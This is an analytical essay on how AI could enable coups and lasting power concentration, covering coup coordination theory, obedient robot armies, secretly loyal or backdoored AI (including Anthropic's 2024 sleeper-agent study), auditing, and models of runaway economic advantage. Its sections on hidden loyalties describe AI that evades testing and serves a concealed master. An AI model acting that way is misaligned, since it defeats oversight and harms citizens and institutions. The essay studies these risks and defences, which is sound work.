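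### How officers choose sides

In the fast version, someone takes control of a state, which until now has required soldiers. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power*, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports Singh's finding that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt in that period.

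Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. An officer may face a firing squad for joining a coup that fails or resisting one that succeeds. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they expected to win, and their expectations depended on what they thought other officers expected.

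Plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcasting station. Singh explained in Foreign Policy's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) that a broadcast, unlike a social media post, lets each officer know that all the others have heard the same thing. The best message claims victory rather than asking for help, and the Kellogg Institute quotes Singh's version as "We've already won."

During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting them. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament. In Turkey in 2016, plotters made a newsreader announce their coup on television. Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the announcement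 lacked credibility, partly because nobody knew who was in charge. President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. German officers abandoned the July 1944 plot when they learned Hitler was alive, because they knew their soldiers would not turn against him. Singh concludes that street protests rarely stop a coup, but protesters helped stop one in Turkey. His data start in 1950, so they leave out the strike against Kapp.

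### What obedient machines change

A simple model shows how machines could affect this game. Suppose each commander joins a coup if a large enough share of the army seems likely to join, and that the share they require is spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent. The tipping point is then 50 per cent. If everyone expects 40 per cent of the army to join, only a third of commanders do, so expectations fall and the coup collapses. If everyone expects 60 per cent, two thirds join and the coup grows.

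Now replace a share *m* of the army with machines that always obey the plotters. The tipping point *x* is the solution of

x = m + (1 − m)(x − 0.2) / 0.6

| Share of the army that is obedient machines | Share that commanders must expect to join |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 32% |
| 20% | 20% |

In the model, plotters don't need to persuade anybody if machines they control make up more than 20 per cent of the army. The machines move first, the commanders who need to see the least support join next, and the rest follow. But if more than 20 per cent of the army is machines that always refuse to take part, a coup collapses even if every human commander joins at first. Automating the army could therefore make coups much easier or almost impossible, depending on whom the machines obey.

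The numbers are invented, and the model treats a machine as equal to a human unit, which today's machines are not. The model also covers only seizing power, not governing afterwards. Kapp took Berlin but could not govern because workers went on strike. If AI could have run the ministries and power stations, he might not have needed those workers.

### Office-holders, hidden masters and private armies

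Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so having military robots obey that person would seem natural. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first. The president could then seize power with a single illegal order if the robots put the president above the law.

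Military competition would encourage such haste. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators because machines are faster and possibly cheaper. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their *adversaries* keep people in control, since people can disobey and fully autonomous weapons might lack compassion.

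Office workers may be easier to replace than soldiers. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the American tax agency a list of political enemies to investigate, and he locked it in a safe instead of acting on it. A tax system staffed by AI loyal to the president would have started the audits, and might have been able to examine every opponent in the country. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that modern democracies decay more often through leaders who expand their own powers than through classic coups.

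The second risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would help train its successor to have the same loyalty, and years later an army might buy a system descended from it. Even thorough testing by the army could come too late, because the AI would know how to pass the tests.

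Researchers have already built crude versions of hidden loyalties. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, though the team knew what it had hidden. Forethought conceded in 2025 that inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a leading model unnoticed would be very difficult while people still did most of the technical work, but AI now does much more of that work.

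The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Besides helping a plotter hack, it might help with the problem Singh describes. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a plotter who controlled it could have it tell them all at once that the army had already backed the coup. This would work like a captured radio station, because officers would know that their colleagues were getting the same message.

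A company could also build an army in secret. In another Forethought scenario, a government tries to break up a company that owns huge robot factories, and the chief executive uses them to make thousands of tiny drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that someone outside the state might build an automated force from scratch. This route seems the least likely, because a head of state can buy a loyal army openly, while a company would need explosives, materials and space for testing that inspectors could look for.

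### Law, elections, habit and property

One reply is that rulers already obey rules they could break. How long they would continue depends on why they obey.

Courts have no troops of their own. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower sent a thousand paratroopers to escort them in. The ruling took effect because the president chose to enforce it and the soldiers obeyed him. If all the soldiers were machines that obeyed only the president, courts could still restrain everyone else, but the president only as long as he let them.

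If a ruler had automated forces, elections could fail to remove him the first time he lost. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, lost an election and refused to leave. West African troops crossed the border in January, the head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight, and Jammeh went into exile. Robots programmed to obey Jammeh would have fought the West African troops if he had ordered it.

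The habit of leaving office after a defeat might last longer. Most politicians in old democracies have never considered staying on, and owning robot soldiers would not immediately change that. But it takes only one leader without the habit to refuse to leave. Well-trained machines can also reliably follow the law, but whoever controls their training can change that in days, while a dictator needs years to replace a professional officer corps.

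Property gives its owners some protection when their ruler needs investors, but that protection is limited. In 2003 Russia's government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and the state soon owned the main part of his oil company. Other investors stayed because there was still money to make. A ruler whose robots could build their own factories would not need outside investors, and could take property without slowing growth. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would not solve this, since the ruler could take those as well.

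### Machines that refuse

If force is automated, the main safeguard has to be in the machines or in the rules for commanding them. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. It also suggests requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of weapons, or letting each officer control only a few. A more speculative idea is to forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Human-controlled off-switches, built separately from the AI, could stop weapons used in a coup despite these safeguards.

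It is hard to make machines refuse unlawful orders when people disagree about what the law is. Suppose a president and a legislature each accuse the other of breaking the constitution. Machines that always sided with the president would help him take over. Machines that always deferred to a court would let the judges take over, whereas human soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government. Machines that interpreted the law for themselves might act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Forethought proposes testing the machines on enormous numbers of strange cases before using them, which would find many errors but not all.

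Generals would also worry that a system might mistakenly refuse lawful orders in wartime. If it refused one in 1,000 and received 10,000 a day, it would refuse ten a day. An army losing a war would want to turn off the system's ability to refuse, and a leader planning a coup could give the same reason for doing so.

Human soldiers react differently to a legally doubtful order, and a few refusals can make the others hesitate. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike, so if a leader uses AI to find a legal argument that gets one copy to comply, the same argument will probably work on the rest.

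### Several suppliers and independent audits

Buying from several suppliers would reduce this risk. Suppose an automated army has four equal suppliers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. The chance that at least one has done so is about 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single supplier. But a single disloyal supplier would control only a quarter of the army, and the other three quarters could resist. Armies have long divided their soldiers in a similar way, so that no commander controls them all.

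The suppliers also have to be independent in the tools and infrastructure they rely on. If four companies build the robots but use the same AI to design them, a hidden loyalty in that AI could still spread to the whole army. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Even four honest suppliers depend on a single company if they all run their systems in its data centres.

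Forethought wants auditors looking for hidden loyalties to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data, and the code that produced them, because a loyalty may be easier to find in the training than in the finished model. After an audit, the developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and give the fingerprint to several organisations. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, so anybody who had it could check whether the army was using the model the auditors had approved.

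A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since the audit. If the model already had the loyalty and the auditors missed it, the fingerprint will still match. Auditors with weaker AI than the developer are likely to miss more, and auditors who borrow the developer's AI may be relying on a system with the same loyalty.

### When the overseer is the danger

Only a state can force companies to accept most of these measures, but Hadshar warned that closer oversight could also make it easier for officials to seize power. The danger would be greatest if a government merged the leading developers into one national project. That could improve security and let researchers slow down, since they would have no domestic rivals. But outsiders would have no equally good AI to help them check the project's work, and the army would have only one supplier. Forethought illustrates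 this with an invented official, Nathan Reeves, who runs such a project, replaces its researchers with AI loyal to him, and secretly builds the same loyalty into the army's new weapons. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they do create one, legislators from every major party, the courts and preferably allied governments should oversee it, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its models. Legislators would need technical staff and good AI before a crisis began, because a president could most easily argue during a crisis that there was no time to consult them.

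## Whether an early advantage grows or fades

A group with the best AI could combine hacking, forecasting, trading and automated labour. It could use stolen information to improve its forecasts, trade on those forecasts, spend the profits on compute, and use the compute to run more AI workers, which could then do more hacking and forecasting. Even if no single activity gave the group much control over others, repeating this cycle might increase its advantage enough to do so.

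### How the channels feed one another

How far an early advantage grows depends on whether each pass through the loop produces a larger or smaller gain than the one before. Suppose the group gets 10 per cent more compute, which earns enough to add another 5 per cent, then another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain approaches 20 per cent. If the first 10 per cent instead led to another 12, and that ratio held, each pass would add more than the last. The ratio depends on how strongly each step in the loop responds to the step before it. These responses multiply, so one very weak step can make the gains shrink even if the others are strong.

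Criminals have already traded on stolen information. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers in Ukraine stole more than 100,000 press releases from newswires before publication, and traders used them to buy and sell shares. American regulators put the profits at more than $100 million. A few years later, the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin and his partners hacked two firms that companies use to file reports with regulators, and made about $90 million in less than three years. An unpublished earnings report contains exactly the information a trader needs, but most stolen messages don't. These profits are also tiny compared with the $60 billion a year that superior trading might earn, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in legal revenue would be foolish to risk prosecution for them.

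On the public evidence, turning forecasts into trading profits is the weakest step, because language models have not shown a reliable edge in public tests. For a group that did have an edge, it could in theory be the strongest step, because the largest possible profit rises with the cube of the edge. A 10 per cent larger edge would raise that maximum by about 33 per cent.

Turning money into compute takes time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 15 months to 5.5 years. Until new factories open, the group would have to outbid others for a limited supply. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data-centre boom has already raised the price of memory chips. But outbidding a rival for existing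 supply would widen the group's lead more than buying the same number of additional chips. If the group and its rival would otherwise have 1 million chips each, buying 200,000 additional ones gives the group a lead of 1.2 to 1, while taking 200,000 of the rival's share gives it a lead of 1.5 to 1.

The step from compute to workers is the most reliable. At a rough guess of $40,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of a data centre, $60 billion would buy 1.5 million of them. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's chips, these could do the work of about 22 million people on tasks that AI can already do.

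The group can avoid the weakest step by selling its AI's work instead of trading. AI companies already rent out models, spend the revenue on chips, and use the chips to build and run better models. Adding crime to this loop would endanger the whole business. If hacking and illegal trading each had an independent 10 per cent chance a year of being discovered, a company that did both would have about a 35 per cent chance of keeping both secret for five years (0.9¹⁰). The more serious arguments about compounding therefore concern ordinary output and reinvestment.

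### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if a whole country reinvested its output in AI and robots. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A richer country can buy more machines, but it can't quickly add people to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, they would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up.

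Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

*Y₀* is a country's starting output and *t* is the time in years. The growth rate is a constant, *k*, times current output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.01, the leader's starting output is 3 and the follower's is 1.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
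|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.11 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 30 | 1.43 | 21 | 30% |

Shortly after year 33 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can apply only until energy, materials or something else runs short. Davidson thinks that before then, growth could become fast enough for output to double in weeks.

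Much slower growth could still produce an enormous gap. If one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both follow the same growth path, 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years. A 14-year lead then spans seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

### Trade, chips, copying and precedent

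Countries that trade with each other also grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries formed a trading bloc with the same technology, the bloc would be the leader in the table and the United States would be the follower. A country would therefore need to produce more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind.

Davidson thinks the United States might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and a similar eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 70 per cent. The comparison is generous, because Britain's rise took 400 years and still left it with less than a tenth of world output. An alliance would start much closer, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia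 together already produce slightly more than half.

A leader would also struggle to make everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, compared with nearly 48 years at today's growth rate, so an ambitious leader might accept the loss.

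The losses might also be unequal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one. The data-centre boom already shows American dependence on foreign factories. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the construction has raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of what it is investing in.

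Davidson is least sure about diffusion, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models. American AI companies would also earn the most by working with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, German engineers might use an American model to learn how to turn a car plant into a robot plant. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firm could keep most of the gain, the German government could tax it, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany.

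To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Davidson can see two ways that might happen. A small group might seize the country and want to dominate other countries, or an alliance might extend today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

Copying might be too slow for followers to catch up. Suppose AI lets the leader invent things 100 times as fast as before, while engineers elsewhere have no comparable AI and still need a year to reproduce a new product. By the time they finish, the leader has made what used to be a century of progress. Followers whose AI was only slightly worse would stay much closer. A supplier such as ASML could also reject a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for the runner-up to make a better one. Diffusion is therefore a strong reason to expect an early advantage to fade while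 rivals are a few months behind and progress is fairly slow, but a weak one if the leader gets far ahead during an intelligence explosion.

The leader's allies might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a government can stop part of its country from breaking away. The point about governments is convincing, but it only helps when the leader is a single country, and an alliance is more likely than a single country to start with a majority.

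A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking resources that nobody owns, such as the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected much of the rest would be very hard to catch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but other countries would have to enforce it against the leader.

### A company with nine months

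Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and before losing that monopoly it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. He values the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

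| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AI can do all human work, which is far too slow for the company to succeed. He later moved the starting point to after an intelligence explosion, when AI would be better at designing factories. He then found the company's success more plausible, but still unlikely.

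OpenAI doubled its stock of chips about every six months in 2024 and 2025, but it bought them from companies that already had factories. In this scenario, the machines would have to build more machines, along with the mines and power stations to supply them. The starting sum is easier to imagine, since Anthropic has already committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing.

A company could keep its technology from rivals more easily than a country could, because a single management team decides what to sell. But its government would have strong reasons to stop the company, since anyone with that much industry could quickly build an army. The company would have to hold off the courts, the regulators and the police for the whole nine months.

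### The RAND model

Sytsma uses a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower, to find out when a lead grows and when it fades. The model assumes that AI can do any human job and works reliably. Sytsma says the leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if its gains reinforce each other so strongly that, without a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. The leader can have this advantage without being able to command anyone.

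The model follows the gaps between the two economies in technology, in deployment (how widely each uses its AI) and in computing hardware. Three feedbacks can widen them:

- Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, which encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this a flywheel.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, better technology and higher income.

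Copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment work against them. If *x* is the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap, then once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful,

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

A negative *λ₁* or *λ₂* means the corresponding gap would shrink if left alone. *β* measures how much deployment improves technology, and *ρ* measures how much technology encourages deployment. Small gaps grow if *λ₁* + *λ₂* is positive or *βρ* exceeds *λ₁λ₂*.

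For example, if *λ₁* and *λ₂* are both −0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3 instead, the gaps eventually double about every seven years, although each gap would fade without the other. Because the gaps are logarithms of ratios, doubling a gap turns a threefold lead into a ninefold one.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the settings at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

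| Head start | Investment | Runs that converge | Runs that reach a hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the two economies converge. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but still less than a hundredfold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. If the two start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

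Hundredfold gaps also appeared in 82 runs where technology leads did not reinforce themselves. In 80 of these, the leader kept turning income into hardware faster than the follower could. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that these gaps took longer to develop, with a median of about 14.5 years compared with about 10 when technology leads do reinforce themselves.

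Sytsma then replayed the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, with the follower resisting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its access to hardware, while "ecosystem containment" mainly keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that the strongest version of each policy prevented within the 20 years.

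| Policy | Technology leads reinforce themselves | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. When technology leads reinforced themselves, strong denial (withholding things the leader needs) prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower started early enough. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may have nothing the leader needs. The policy is realistic only if the follower or its allies control something that the leader does need, as the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

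### Why the results are not probabilities

The 39 to 62 per cent figures in the table of simulations depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the settings, so they are not estimates of how likely extreme dominance is. A technology lead is self-reinforcing when *λ₁* is above zero, and *λ₁* was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50. It was therefore above zero in 62.5 per cent of draws (0.50 ÷ 0.80) before the simulations began. Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, it was above zero in 96 per cent.

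About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a self-reinforcing technology lead, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 per cent of the others did. A reader who accepts the rest of the model but thinks self-reinforcement is more or less likely can reweight the results.

| Chance that technology leads reinforce themselves | Share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
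|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% | 51% |

Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 is a guess, based on the assumption that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research stays with the leader and the follower copies the rest. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give a limit of 0.21, and 41 per cent of draws would be self-reinforcing. The limit also cannot hold for 20 years, because at 0.50 a 1 per cent technology lead would grow in that time to a ratio with 96 digits.

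There is some evidence that AI research could speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for *r*, which must exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. But *r* only describes how quickly a developer improves. A separate quantity, *λ₁*, describes whether its lead over another developer grows. Two developers could both accelerate and stay level if each kept copying the other.

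Even less evidence supports the ranges for *β* and *ρ*. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence on these effects. With ranges that wide, the flywheel is nearly always strong. With unlimited hardware, it would make gaps grow in about 86 per cent of the draws where technology leads fade by themselves, but in the simulations hardware shortages usually stopped it.

The discouraging results for intervention also depend on the limits Sytsma set on the follower's actions. Even strong denial lowers *λ₁* by only 0.06, so a starting value of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the lead still reinforces itself. A ban on training new models, or a war, would change *λ₁* far more.

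### Will growth explode?

A country can outgrow the rest of the world within a few decades only if its economy grows much faster than any rich country's has before. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this could happen. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

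An earlier review by Trammell and Korinek puts more weight on physical production. They found that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not be enough by itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models let any number of researchers work usefully at the same time, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The article still predicts that automated research will cause an explosion, though perhaps a later one.

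Most economists expect far less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, that asked them to imagine AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing by only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, gives the economists' 80 per cent range as 1 to 7 per cent. The economists pointed out that power stations and data centres take years to build, that businesses are slow to adopt new tools, and that the population is ageing.

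The 3.5 per cent forecast already assumed extremely capable AI, so AI's quick improvement since the survey doesn't refute it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what such AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline and contrast this with forecasts by people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned 10 to 15 per cent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the investor whose fund lost heavily in 2026, has written of 30 per cent or more.

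The table shows how these rates would affect a country that now produces a quarter of the world's output, if the rest of the world grew by 2 per cent a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Leader's share of world output after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29% |
| 4.5% | 32% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 30% | 93% |

If Moll and Imas are right, no single country will come close to outgrowing the world in the next 15 years. If Amodei is right, the United States might reach the majority that Davidson's argument requires, but only if the technology hardly helps other countries.

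The data so far fit the economists' view. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on American productivity still appears small. But explosive growth would also start slowly. In the example with Davidson's formula, the leader's growth rises only from 3 to 4.3 per cent in the first ten years. An earlier sign would be robots and factories that took less and less time to build more robots and factories. Software alone could not give one country most of the world's industry, though it could make its owners very rich.

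### Rivals with armies

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, and Sytsma models income rather than military power. Both omissions matter because a poor country with nuclear weapons can still refuse a rich one's demands. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea disarm. A much richer leading country might eventually pay for defences that could stop every missile, but it would have to build them before its rivals reacted.

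*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly lead to military dominance. On one view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. A country could then have much better AI than its rivals for several years without being able to manufacture enough weapons to defeat them.

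Rivals might also use force to stop the leader from growing. In the example using Davidson's formula, the leader is 3.9 times as large as the follower after ten years and 21 times as large after 30, so a follower that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack early. Sytsma found that early intervention works best, and this applies to bombing as well as to export controls.

States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They might not do so over AI, because leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But they might risk even nuclear war if they could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Secrecy could therefore make an attack less likely, but it would also make it harder for the leading state to convince others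 that its intentions were peaceful.

Countries trying to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons have sometimes attacked and sometimes held back. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq from making a nuclear bomb. In the early 1960s the American government considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A large data centre is easier to find than a secret laboratory. But if the leader in AI were the United States or China, bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

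The leader can make war less likely by giving its rivals less to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that it only has to make them confident enough that it won't trample them, not win their complete trust. Promises alone would be weak reassurance, because the leader could break them more easily as its lead grew. Giving other countries chips and copies of its models to keep on their own territory would be more convincing, since the leader could not easily take them back, but it would also reduce the lead.

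In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it encourages an all-out race. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could keep its AI running after an attack, its rivals would gain less by striking first. But those rivals would also lose one way of stopping the country from outgrowing them, so they would need some other reason to feel safe.
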